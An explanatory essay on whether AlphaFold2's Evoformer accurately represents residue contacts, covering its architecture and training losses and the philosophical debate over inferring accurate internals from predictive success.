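# Testing whether a module inside a scientific AI system, such as AlphaFold2's Evoformer, represents its subject accurately

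## What the Evoformer is supposed to encode

AlphaFold2 is a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020, DeepMind entered it in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold2's median error at CASP14 in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

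The network's first stage, the Evoformer, compares the protein with its evolutionary relatives and builds a large array of numbers describing pairs of positions in the chain. The second stage, the structure module, turns that array into atomic coordinates. The designers meant the Evoformer to work out which parts of the chain lie close together, but they did not specify how the numbers should represent this, and ordinary users never look at them. Whether the array holds the right information is therefore an empirical question. It is also contested, because some philosophers hold that predictions this good are themselves evidence that the Evoformer is accurate.

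### Residues, contacts and correlated mutations

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty common kinds. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. All residues have the same few backbone atoms, including the alpha carbon, and differ in the side chain attached to the alpha carbon. The first atom of the side chain is the beta carbon. Glycine, the smallest residue, has no beta carbon. In water the chain folds, and its folded shape largely determines what the protein binds to and which reactions it speeds up.

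Two residues are in contact when they lie closer in space than a cutoff, usually 8 Å between their beta carbons. Some studies measure between alpha carbons instead, so their figures are not interchangeable with those based on beta carbons. Residues near each other in the chain are almost always in contact. Contacts between residues far apart in the chain, such as the 12th and the 90th, are more informative because a handful of them rules out most of the ways the chain could fold. A contact map is a square table that marks every pair in contact.

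Evolution leaves evidence of which residues touch in a folded protein. Related proteins in different species usually keep the same fold while their sequences drift apart. Suppose that residue 12 carries a positive charge and sits against a negative charge on residue 90. A mutation that reverses the first charge weakens the fold, and a second mutation that reverses the other can restore it. A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) lines up the target sequence with its relatives so that corresponding residues share a column. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026), a walkthrough of the system with runnable code, describes how compensating mutations over millions of years make the columns for the two positions vary together.

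Correlation is only a hint, though. If residue 12 touches residue 50 and residue 50 touches residue 90, then columns 12 and 90 can correlate without any contact between them, and shared ancestry produces correlations of its own. For about a decade the standard remedy was a Potts model, borrowed from statistical physics. It assigns each possible sequence a₁…a_L a probability proportional to

exp( Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ),

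where the h terms capture the preference of each position for certain amino acids and the J terms capture direct coupling between two positions. As Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, explain, the fitted model reproduces the pair frequencies in the alignment and otherwise assumes as little as possible. Pairs with large J terms are the candidates for contact. All of this needs enough sequences to count. For AlphaFold2 itself, Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially once the typical position has fewer than about 30 aligned sequences, and that going beyond about 100 brings only small gains.

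### From pairwise distances to a shape

Knowing which residues lie close together is nearly as good as knowing a protein's shape, because the distances between residues far outnumber the shape's degrees of freedom. With one atom per residue, a protein of N residues has 3N − 6 degrees of freedom and N(N − 1)/2 pairwise distances. For 100 residues, that is 294 degrees of freedom and 4,950 distances.

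Classical multidimensional scaling recovers the shape from the distances. It squares every distance, subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adds back the overall mean, and multiplies by −½. This gives the table of inner products between residue positions, measured from the centre of the protein. If the distances are exact, the table has three eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, and these, suitably scaled, are the x, y and z coordinates. Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, use this method to turn distances decoded from inside an AlphaFold2-type network into shapes they can compare with real ones.

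A perfect table of distances determines a protein's shape only up to reflection. Each of the three eigenvectors is equally valid with its sign reversed, and reversing one of them turns the shape into its mirror image without changing any distance. Real proteins occur in only one of the two mirror-image forms (their helices, for instance, are nearly all right-handed), so identifying the correct form requires information beyond the distances.

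Because there are more distances than unknowns, a table of distances that are each predicted separately will almost never describe a possible object. The simplest condition it can break is the triangle inequality, which requires the distance from i to j to be no more than the distance from i to k plus the distance from k to j.

### When the map was an open product

Until 2020 most leading programs worked in separate steps. One program extracted correlation statistics from the alignment. A neural network turned these into a contact map or, later, a distogram, which gives a probability distribution over distance ranges for every pair of residues. A folding engine such as Rosetta, built on physical rules rather than machine learning, then searched for the chain shape that best fitted the predicted distances. The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in the 2018 contest, still had this form.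 Its network predicted a distogram and the likely backbone angles, and an optimiser then adjusted the chain by gradient descent to satisfy both (Bertoline, Lima and colleagues, 2023, *Before and after AlphaFold2*).

Checking whether the first stage represented the protein accurately was routine, because anyone could inspect the contact map it passed to the folding engine. The usual score was precision, the share of the most confidently predicted contacts that were present in the experimental structure. When a final structure was wrong, one could check whether the map was wrong or the folding engine had failed on a good map.

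Bouatta and colleagues point out that nobody could optimise the parts of this arrangement together. They add that the predicted distances often contradicted one another, even violating the triangle inequality, and the folding engine had to reconcile them. Several groups tried to train a single network end to end. The review *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (2022) attributes the failure of the early attempts to a poor choice of structural representation.

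AlphaFold2 is end-to-end, meaning that the whole path from alignment to coordinates is one differentiable calculation. Training can therefore trace an error in the final atom positions back through every step and adjust all the parameters at once. The search for related sequences is not part of this calculation. The first stage now passes the second a table of vectors instead of a table of distances. Bouatta and colleagues call this table a "generalized" distogram. The term describes the table's role fairly, but only by analogy, and researchers must decide how to read a vector before they can score it against a crystal structure.

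### From alignment to pair representation

A run starts with the target sequence. Standard search tools collect and align related sequences and look for templates, which are experimental structures of related proteins. The network converts this material into two arrays. The MSA representation holds 256 numbers for every residue of every aligned sequence, and the pair representation holds 128 numbers for every ordered pair of residues in the target. *FastFold* (2022), a paper on speeding up the training, gives these sizes. For a protein of 100 residues, the pair representation contains 1.28 million numbers. None of its 128 channels has an assigned meaning.

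The pair representation starts with almost no information about the fold. According to Hayduk, it is first built from terms for the two kinds of amino acid and a term for how far apart they sit along the chain, capped at 32 positions. Before the first Evoformer block, it also receives a contribution from a larger batch of related sequences, processed with less computation, and the geometry of any templates. Templates complicate testing, because if a relative's known structure went in at the start, finding its distances inside the network later is weak evidence that the network worked them out.

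The Evoformer then applies 48 blocks in series. Each block performs the same sequence of operations, the first three of which act on the MSA representation. These rely heavily on attention, which replaces each vector with a weighted average of others, using weights that the network computes from the vectors.

The block begins by mixing information along each aligned sequence. For residue i in sequence s, the weight on residue j is

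softmaxⱼ( q_si · k_sj / √c + b_ij ),

where q and k are learned projections of the MSA vectors, c is their length, and b_ij is a number computed from the pair vector for i and j. Through b, whatever the pair representation already contains about two residues affects how the alignment gets processed. A second attention step mixes information down each column, across species, and a small feed-forward network follows.

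Next the block writes the evolutionary evidence into the pair representation. It takes two projections of the MSA vectors, a and b, and adds to the pair vector a linear function of

(1/S) Σ_s a_si ⊗ b_sj,

which is the average over all S sequences of every product between a feature of residue i and a feature of residue j. An average of products is the main ingredient of a covariance, so this step can pick up the correlated mutations that the Potts model used to extract, with the difference that training chooses the features.

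The remaining operations work only on the pair representation, and most involve triangles of residues. The triangle multiplicative update changes the vector for the pair (i, j) by a gated linear function of Σₖ a_ik ⊙ b_jk, where a and b are projections of pair vectors and ⊙ is channel-by-channel multiplication. For each residue k, it combines information about the pairs (i, k) and (j, k). A second version uses the reversed pairs (k, i) and (k, j), two attention steps use the same triangles, and another feed-forward network ends the block.

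Jumper and colleagues use triangles because a description by pairs can correspond to a single three-dimensional structure only if it satisfies many constraints, including the triangle inequality. The design makes it easy for the network to reconcile the three sides of a triangle but does not force it to. Five years after the architecture appeared, Khire and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody before them had directly tested whether the pair representation satisfies such constraints.

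### The distogram head and its loss

AlphaFold2 was trained to predict distances between residues from its final pair representation, as well as to produce accurate final coordinates. Without the distance objective, it would be hard to say what the pair representation should contain, because any code that the structure module could use would do. The distogram head predicts the distances by applying a single linear map to each 128-number vector in the representation and converting the result into probabilities over 64 distance ranges. According to Hayduk, who follows the technical supplement, the ranges have equal width and cover 2 to 22 Å between beta carbons (alpha carbons for glycine), with everything further apart falling in the last one. Each range is therefore about 0.3 Å wide. Adding up the probabilities below 8 Å gives the probability of a contact.

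During training the head's output enters a cross-entropy loss,

L_dist = −(1/N²) Σᵢⱼ Σ_b y_ij(b) log p_ij(b),

where p_ij(b) is the predicted probability that the distance between i and j falls in range b, and y_ij(b) is 1 for the range that contains the true distance and 0 for all others. The loss is small only if the network puts high probability on the true distance for most pairs. Since the map from vectors to probabilities is linear, the information has to sit in the final pair representation in a fairly plain form.

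The designers explicitly trained the Evoformer's pair array to predict distances, so asking whether it represents them accurately tests it against their own target rather than a concept imposed from outside. But this distance loss is limited in three ways. It applies to the output of the 48th block, so it affects the earlier blocks only indirectly. It treats a pair of residues 25 Å apart the same as a pair 60 Å apart. It is also one of several losses, and the others score the final coordinates, the restoration of masked entries in the alignment, and the model's estimates of its own accuracy.

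Most of the "true" distances in the distogram loss were an earlier model's predictions. Jumper and colleagues first trained a model on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, and used it to predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences. They then trained the final model from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from those predictions, filtered for high confidence, and one quarter from experimental structures. This improved accuracy considerably, but an error that the earlier model made with confidence could become a label in the final model's training.

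### Coordinates, recycling and confidence

The structure module receives the pair representation and the single representation, which comes from the target sequence's row of the MSA representation. It treats each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation. All the bodies start at the origin, facing the same way, and eight blocks then move and turn them step by step. *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025) notes that these blocks share one set of weights. A final calculation places the side chains.

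In each block of the structure module, an attention step sets how strongly residue j influences residue i. The weight depends on the single representation, the pair vector for i and j, and how close the two residues currently are. The pair vector is also part of the information passed from j to i. Jumper and colleagues call this the primary way in which the pair representation controls the structure. The distogram head is a side branch whose output never reaches the structure module. So a good distogram shows that a linear map can extract distances from the pair representation, but the structure module might be using other features of the same vectors, or the single representation.

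The main loss on the coordinates is the frame-aligned point error. It aligns the predicted and true structures on one residue's rigid body, measures each atom's distance from its true position, caps large errors, and repeats this for every residue. This alignment allows rotation and translation but not reflection, so a mirror-image protein scores badly. Jumper and colleagues name this loss as the main source of handedness in AlphaFold2. Because the loss's gradient runs back into the Evoformer, the pair representation may well contain information about orientation that a table of distances could not hold.

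After one pass, the network feeds its results back in and runs again, which is called recycling. The next pass receives the target's row of the MSA representation, the final pair representation and the distances in the structure just predicted. Four passes through 48 blocks make 192 blocks of computation. Recycling matters for testing the Evoformer because, from the second pass onwards, the pair representation contains distances that the structure module computed. Khire and colleagues switched recycling off for their measurements.

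AlphaFold2 also estimates its own accuracy for each residue. This estimate, the pLDDT, is a prediction of the residue's score on the local distance difference test (lDDT). The lDDT is the fraction of distances between a residue and its neighbours in the true structure that the prediction preserves, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. It is reported on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Across 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, Jumper and colleagues found a good but far from perfect correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual lDDT.

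The TM-score instead measures the overall match. It is the average of 1/(1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²) over the residues after the best superposition of the two structures, where dᵢ is the remaining error at residue i and d₀ is a scale that grows with the length of the protein (about 3.7 Å for 100 residues). It runs from 0 to 1, and above 0.5 the two structures usually share a fold. AlphaFold2 also predicts this score from the pair representation. Because lDDT on alpha carbons uses only distances, a perfect mirror image of the correct structure would get a perfect lDDT but a lower TM-score.

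Most experiments on the inside of such systems use relatives of AlphaFold2. OpenFold is an open-source reproduction of it, with the same 48 blocks. ESMFold uses no alignment and gets its evolutionary information from a language model trained on protein sequences. Bertoline and colleagues report that it has an average TM-score of 0.68 on the CASP14 proteins, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold2 and 0.37 for AlphaFold2 without an alignment. Boltz-1 is an open model similar to AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold2, and generates coordinates by gradually removing noise from random positions. The term "folding trunk" covers the Evoformer and its counterpart in each of these models.

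### Present, correct, used

People discussing whether a folding trunk "represents" contacts tend to conflate three questions, and often cite evidence on one as if it answered the others.

One question is whether the quantity is present, meaning that a simple calculation can recover the distance between two residues from the numbers in the module. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model trained to do this. Khire and colleagues trained probes on the pair representation after every layer of OpenFold to recover the distance in OpenFold's own final prediction. That target is sensible for finding out when the network arrives at its answer, but it cannot show that the answer is right.

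Checking whether the encoded distances are correct requires comparing them with experiment. A probe alone is not enough, because when a prediction fails, the probe might faithfully recover the distances of a wrong structure. Khire and colleagues kept only proteins on which OpenFold achieved a TM-score above 0.7, so their data contain few such cases. Experiment is also a slightly imperfect standard, because many proteins flex or take more than one shape, and most structures in the archive come from crystals. For this reason, Bouatta and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold2 predicts the structure a protein takes under conditions in which it is likely to crystallise. An encoded contact that disagrees with the crystal structure could sometimes be real in the cell.

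A module may contain accurate distances that the rest of the system does not use. Probing the module cannot reveal this, so one has to intervene on it and see whether the predicted structure changes. The kind of intervention matters. Khire and colleagues also skipped certain components of the Evoformer over a range of layers and recorded how far the TM-score fell. A large fall shows that the structure depends on the component, but not that the structure module uses the distances a probe can find there, since skipping a component also disrupts everything else it computes.

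If the trunk encodes a wrong contact and the structure module relies on it, the error ends up in the coordinates. Otherwise, the error does not affect the prediction, and a researcher who finds it with a probe has found a fault only in the encoding. A good final structure is compatible with either case, or with an encoding that is accurate throughout.

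## The view that predictive success shows accurate internal representations

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether successful predictions are evidence that a theory is true. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) extend the question to AI systems, with AlphaFold2 as their main example. They conclude that anyone who infers the truth of scientific theories from their success should similarly infer that an AI system that predicts well probably represents its subject accurately.

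They also think the Evoformer has a task of its own, which is to determine which residues are in contact. They say it would have this task even outside AlphaFold2, because a scientist could use its output to narrow down a protein's possible structures, at least in simple cases. They add that systematically inaccurate representations in the Evoformer "would spell trouble" for AlphaFold2's predictions. Since those predictions are mostly good, it would follow that the Evoformer has no such systematic error.

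Researchers spent years building structures from distance tables like the one the distogram head produces, so the remark about the scientist is easy to support. The remark about trouble is harder to support because Rowbottom and colleagues present it as a natural addition and cite no experiment for it. Most of its support has to come from their general argument.

### From true theories to accurate networks

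That argument is a version of the no miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam put forward in 1975. Scientific theories correctly predict many things that nobody had observed before. If the theories were badly wrong, this would be an extraordinary coincidence, so they are probably at least approximately true. Anti-realists reject the argument, but it is popular with scientific realists, who hold that successful science describes the world roughly as it is, including the parts nobody can observe.

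Rowbottom and colleagues claim only that the version of the argument for theories and the version for AI are either both sound or both unsound. They point out that an anti-realist who finds the conclusion about AI absurd could take that as a reason to reject the original argument too.

To apply the argument to a network, they need a substitute for truth, because AlphaFold2 contains arrays of numbers rather than statements that can be true or false. They use representational accuracy, and they treat truth as a special case of it. A map, for example, can show the Nile at the right length or the wrong one, even though it isn't true or false in the way a sentence is. Many philosophers already think of theories as collections of models rather than sentences, and models are also accurate or inaccurate, so the substitution is a smaller change than it might seem.

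Accuracy comes in degrees. For example, a pendulum model with friction and a periodic push describes a longcase clock better than the simple textbook pendulum. Rowbottom and colleagues require a high degree of accuracy but set no threshold, and they note that most writers on approximate truth set none either. Suppose one pair representation in the Evoformer gives the right answer for 95% of contacts and another for 70%. Both might count as accurate, and we cannot tell from the argument which one good predictions are evidence for.

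### Representation without an interpreter

Some philosophers deny that a network contains any representations. The philosopher of science Ronald Giere held that a model represents something only because a scientist uses it that way. Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so somebody has to specify which resemblances matter. Resemblance also runs in both directions, but representation does not, since a city resembles its map without representing it. Florian Boge, who works on the philosophy of machine learning, similarly holds that talk of representations inside a neural network is at best metaphorical without a human interpreter.

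Rowbottom and colleagues reply that solving Giere's two problems requires a network's states to be about things, but does not require anyone's intentions. A state can be about a protein without the protein being about the network, and it can be about only some of the protein's features. Philosophers of mind already have theories of how brain states can be about things without anyone interpreting them. Some of these theories appeal to causal links between the state and the thing, others to shared structure or the state's function. Rowbottom and colleagues do not choose among them, but argue that all of them allow a network to represent things, and that AlphaFold2's success with proteins would be mysterious if it contained nothing about their shapes.

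A functional theory suits the Evoformer well, because training penalised the pair representation directly for wrong distances. But Rowbottom and colleagues say that accurate representation would explain AlphaFold2's success even if the system had come into existence fully formed, with no training history. On the best-known functional theories, such a system would represent nothing, because a state gets its function from a history of selection. Rowbottom and colleagues could adopt a causal or structural theory instead, but the distance loss would then no longer determine what the pair representation is about.

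Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes representing a target by function from representing it by standing in the right relation to it, and argues that deep learning models do the second, as highly idealised models. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, argues that generic networks with little theory built in do not achieve scientific representation, even on undemanding accounts of it, but thinks that architectural constraints motivated by theory can make up for this. AlphaFold2 is far from generic because of its triangle operations, so it might meet the standard for scientific representation even if a generic network would not.

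### The base-rate fallacy

Let S mean that a system is empirically successful and A that it accurately represents its target. In its simplest form the argument runs:

P(S | A) is high.
P(S | not A) is low.
Therefore P(A | S) is high.

This is a fallacy, because the premises don't specify how common accurate systems are. Suppose that 10 systems in 1,000 are accurate, and that accurate systems succeed 90% of the time and inaccurate ones 10% of the time. Then 9 accurate systems and 99 of the 990 inaccurate ones succeed, so only about 8% of the successful systems (9 of 108) are accurate. Adding a premise that accurate systems are common would repair the inference, but an anti-realist has no reason to grant it.

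Rowbottom and colleagues adopt a repair that Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann published in 2018. Instead of considering one system in isolation, they consider a whole domain, here the predictive AI systems that scientists use, and add the observed frequency of success in it, F, to what is known. The argument becomes:

P(S | A, F) is high.
P(S | not A, F) is low.
Therefore P(A | S, F) is high.

Write h for the first probability, l for the second and s for P(S | F), the overall probability of success. Every success comes from either an accurate or an inaccurate system, so

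s = h · P(A | F) + l · (1 − P(A | F)),

which rearranges to

P(A | F) = (s − l) / (h − l).

The prior probability of accuracy now follows from the two premises and a frequency that one can in principle count. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability that a successful system is accurate:

P(A | S, F) = h · P(A | F) / s.

Rowbottom and colleagues work through an example for theories, setting h to 0.9, l to 0.1 and s to 0.3. The prior is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the posterior is 0.9 × 0.25/0.3 = 0.75. The AI version has the same form, so the argument can work even when most systems don't predict successfully. They suggest in a footnote that a "high" probability must be above 0.5 and plausibly above 0.75. The posterior in their example is exactly at the stricter limit.

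The observed frequency of success is a fair estimate of s only if the system in question is like a random draw from the domain, and the domain has no agreed boundary. Researchers also tend to publish and keep using the systems that work, so a count of known systems would probably overstate s, which would raise the posterior.

### The second premise

The result depends heavily on l, the chance that a system with inaccurate internals succeeds. If l is 0.25 instead of 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the prior falls to 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08, and the posterior to about 0.23. Most successful systems would then have inaccurate internals, even though systems with inaccurate internals still fail three times out of four.

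| Chance of success with inaccurate internals (l) | Prior probability of accuracy | Probability of accuracy given success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

In every row h is 0.9 and s is 0.3.

The first premise matters much less. With l back at 0.1, the posterior is 0.80 if h is 0.6 and 0.74 if h is 1. The reason becomes visible if one writes out the probability that a successful system is inaccurate:

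P(not A | S, F) = (l / s) · (h − s) / (h − l).

The second fraction is at most 1 when s is at least l, so this probability is at most l/s. The important comparison is therefore between the success rate of inaccurate systems and that of systems in general. In a field where 80% of systems succeeded, an l of 0.25 would still leave a posterior of 0.95.

Rowbottom and colleagues decline to estimate h or l for AlphaFold2, but they find it natural to think that l is low. They argue that if AlphaFold2 systematically misrepresented proteins, perhaps by violating geometrical constraints, its predictive success would be far less plausible.

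This example is weaker than it looks. The Evoformer is described as incorporating the triangle inequality, but its design does not guarantee that the pair representation satisfies it. The imagined failure is also severe. Other inaccurate systems could have milder or more regular errors that a later stage might compensate for, and these systems could succeed quite often. Opponents of the argument go further, holding that very different internals can produce identical outputs. If so, intuition is a poor guide to l, and researchers have to estimate it from models whose internals and predictions they can both check.

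### From the whole system to one module

Even a posterior of 0.75 would apply only to AlphaFold2 as a whole. Rowbottom and colleagues chose this scope because one cannot point to a theory inside a network. Following the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, they argue that no prediction comes from an isolated theory anyway.

Rowbottom and colleagues argue that a successful prediction supports the accuracy of all the laws, models and assumptions behind it, taken together. Their example is the discovery of Neptune. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unseen planet must be. He needed Newton's law of gravitation, the laws of mechanics, estimates of the masses of the known planets and a simplified model of the solar system. He also used the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets, to assume that the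 new planet's orbit would be about twice as wide as that of Uranus. The pattern is far from true in general, and Neptune's orbit is only about 1.6 times as wide, but astronomers still found the planet. Rowbottom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to everything AlphaFold2 uses to turn a sequence into a structure.

That makes the argument harder to refute, but it also weakens the inference that any single part is accurate. The Titius–Bode law was a wrong component in a prediction that came out right, and the general argument doesn't rule out that the Evoformer's contacts play a similar role in AlphaFold2. Inferring that the Evoformer is accurate from AlphaFold2's overall accuracy requires a further premise.

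AlphaFold2's layout gives this view some support. The structure module never receives the alignment or the templates, so almost everything it can use to fold a particular protein has to pass through the Evoformer's output. If the final structure is right, the information that determines the fold must have been in that output. This is a good argument, but it does not show that the contacts one reads from the pair representation are correct. The Evoformer and the structure module were trained together, so the structure module could have learned to correct a systematic error in those contacts.

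Alternatively, one could run the no miracles argument for the Evoformer alone. The second premise would then be that AlphaFold2 is unlikely to succeed if the Evoformer is inaccurate. But Rowbottom and colleagues think a similar move in physics, running the argument separately for each law, is misguided. The premise is also harder to defend for one module than for a whole system. If a system can be accurate overall despite a few inaccurate parts, then some systems with an inaccurate module are accurate overall and should succeed often.

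Jumper and colleagues removed components of AlphaFold2 one at a time and measured how much performance fell. Rowbottom and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence of what the modules contribute, and as too coarse to show much about what AlphaFold2 has learned about how sequence relates to structure.

### Quasi-representations

The authors have since revised the argument. The abstract of an undated talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, mentions two unspecified doubts about whether the 2024 version is as plausible as the traditional argument, and introduces a new concept, quasi-representation, in response. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel give the full revised argument in *Explaining AI's successes*, which *Synthese* put online on 15 April 2026. It defines quasi-representations as "entities that would count as representations if they embodied aboutness relations".

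The new argument has the same form as the old one, but A now means that the system quasi-represents its targets. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel present this conclusion as weaker and therefore more plausible. Every representation is also a quasi-representation, so given the system's success, quasi-representation must be at least as probable as representation. They also consider the argument compatible with anti-realism, because one can understand quasi-representation as requiring very little. Their example is GraphCast, an AI system for global weather forecasting.

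Giving up aboutness removes much of the earlier dispute. Boge can deny that the Evoformer's numbers are about anything and still accept that they quasi-represent contacts. The system that pops into existence without a history is no longer a problem either. Quasi-representation also suits what researchers can measure. By comparing distances decoded from the pair representation with a crystal structure, they can find out whether the numbers would be accurate if they were about distances, without settling whether they are.

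Quasi-representation requires so little that it might apply to almost anything, though Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend the concept against charges of triviality and underspecification. For example, a researcher can use a Potts model to extract many correct contacts from the alignment that AlphaFold2 takes as input. If that is enough for quasi-representation, the alignment quasi-represents the contacts before the Evoformer has processed it, and AlphaFold2's success is no evidence that the Evoformer adds anything. To be useful here, the concept has to require more than that someone could extract the contacts by some method.

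### Whether success on new inputs counts

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, object to both versions of the argument. They accept something close to quasi-representation, which they compare to a compressed description of regularities in data, but they dispute the success that is supposed to support it. Philosophers traditionally distinguish predicting a fact from accommodating it, which means building a theory to fit the fact. Only a successful prediction would be a miracle if the theory were wrong. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that most correct outputs of neural networks are closer to accommodation, even on inputs the network has never seen, because training selected the network to fit patterns that the new inputs share with the training data.

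They illustrate this with a small network that detects breast cancer metastases in images of lymph node tissue. They trained it on images from one Dutch hospital and measured how well it ranked images with metastases above images without them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 on unseen slides from the same hospital. A network could reach that score by learning what metastases look like, or by relying partly on how this hospital stains its slides. On images from a second hospital with different staining, the network scored 0.94, which is better evidence that it had learned about metastases.

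They used ESM-2, the protein language model on which ESMFold builds, as a case closer to AlphaFold2. They hid 15% of the residues in 300 proteins and had the model fill them in. These proteins entered a curated database in 2026, about five years after ESM-2's training data. They also used ESM-2's encodings to measure each protein's distance from its nearest neighbours in a sample of the training data, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as far apart as possible). With ten neighbours, the median distance for correct answers was 0.17, so most of the new proteins were fairly close to old ones. However, the measure is rough because it averages over all the residues of a protein, and such averages may be close together even for proteins with little in common.

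Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that defenders of the argument face a dilemma. If success requires prediction in the strict sense, networks almost never achieve it. If correct answers on unfamiliar inputs are enough, the success is no miracle, because selection during training explains it.

Rowbottom and colleagues had answered a similar objection in 2024, using an analogy from the philosopher Jarrett Leplin. Strict qualifying rules explain why Wimbledon finalists are so good, but not what makes these particular players good. Similarly, training explains how DeepMind obtained a network that predicts well, but one can still ask what about the trained network makes its predictions correct. This seems a fair answer to the second half of the dilemma. If AlphaFold2 predicts new proteins correctly because they share patterns with old ones, then those patterns are part of what it has captured, however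 it did so.

The hospital example raises a problem that the Wimbledon analogy does not. Researchers both train and test AlphaFold2 mostly on structures derived from crystals. Its good test scores could partly reflect regularities in how proteins pack into crystals, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these from regularities in how proteins fold in the cell.

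## The view that reliable predictions do not need accurate internals

A biologist who plans an experiment around an AlphaFold2 structure needs the structure to be right, but she may not care how the network arrived at it. Several philosophers hold that people can have good reason to trust a network's predictions without knowing what its internals represent. Some go further and claim that reliable networks often work in ways that don't resemble what they predict. The first claim is compatible with the no miracles argument, but the second threatens it, because it implies that systems with inaccurate internals often succeed.

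### Grounds for trust outside the algorithm

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) contrasts two ways of justifying belief in an algorithm's output. The internalist view requires tracing how the algorithm reached the output and having reasons to think the tracing is correct. Durán defends an externalist alternative, computational reliabilism, which holds that believing the output is justified if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. The idea comes from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified when the process behind it usually yields true beliefs.

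People still need evidence that an algorithm is reliable, and Durán calls the sources of this evidence reliability indicators. Technical indicators include validation against measured data, tests on data unlike the training data, and the past successes and failures of the same methods. Other indicators concern how well the designers built established scientific knowledge into the algorithm, and whether its results survive replication and debate among scientists. For AlphaFold2, the CASP14 contest is a strong technical indicator because the entrants could not have seen the answers. People can use all of this evidence without following the computation from input to output. Durán compares this to trusting a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics and trained observers can judge what it shows.

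Durán defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, so it is more than a track record. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that its outputs justify any belief about who is a criminal, because criminality is a legal and social category and the network has no connection to what researchers know about criminality.

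This example is in tension with the idea that internals don't matter, because the main complaint about the classifier is that it bases its answers on the wrong thing. Durán can make this complaint because his indicators cover an algorithm's design as well as its performance. So his position is that one can assess reliability without inspecting the trained network, which leaves open whether inspecting it would add anything.

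Kieval and Westerblad argue in *Deep Learning as Method-Learning* that AlphaFold2's builders understood in practice how to make such networks generalise, and that this gives principled grounds for relying on the system even if nobody can explain what the trained network does. For example, the builders knew that attention is good at finding dependencies between distant positions in a sequence, which is where the most informative contacts lie. But Kieval and Westerblad also write that triangle attention forces the learned distances to obey the triangle inequality, which overstates what the design guarantees. Researchers who know the design therefore still need to measure what the network learned.

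### Useful without resembling the target

The philosopher Emily Sullivan rejects what she calls the ML representation hypothesis, the assumption that a machine learning model must resemble its target for people to learn about the target from it. Oh and Jin (2026) summarise her reasons in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Networks often predict well from correlations that have little to do with the causes of the phenomenon. They are still useful if scientists have an interpretative function, a rule for translating facts about the model into claims about the world. For instance, the scale on a thermometer translates the height of the mercury into a temperature, even though the mercury doesn't resemble warmth.

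AlphaFold2's distogram head is a rule of this kind, since it translates each pair vector into a distance. Sullivan could accept that these distances are correct and still deny that the vectors resemble a protein. Her view of contacts would then be close to that of Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, who now claim only that successful networks quasi-represent their targets. The mercury column would probably meet their criterion too. Much of the dispute about resemblance therefore does not affect whether the decoded distances are right.

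Sullivan also holds that a model's opacity does not prevent scientists from understanding a phenomenon through it. Kieval and Westerblad report that she instead blames "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. For the Evoformer's contacts, the link is fairly strong from the start, because biologists already knew that correlated mutations indicate contacts. A claim that the Evoformer's operations follow the order in which a chain folds would have no comparable support.

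### Two models with identical outputs

Oh and Jin examine a common way of using AI in science. Researchers train a network to predict a phenomenon reliably, apply a method that explains what the network relies on, and conclude that the phenomenon works as the explanation describes. Oh and Jin argue that this conclusion would not follow even if the network were perfectly reliable, meaning its outputs always matched what happens in the world, and the explanation were perfectly faithful, meaning it described the network correctly.

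Suppose that two models are perfectly reliable, giving the correct output for every possible input, but only one has an internal structure that matches the structure of the phenomenon. Each model can be explained faithfully, and the two explanations will differ because the internals differ. Reliability depends only on a model's outputs, and an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the model, so neither measure identifies the model that matches the phenomenon. A scientist who happens to have the matching model, and who believes what its explanation suggests about the world, is right by luck, because the other model would have given her the same grounds for a false belief.

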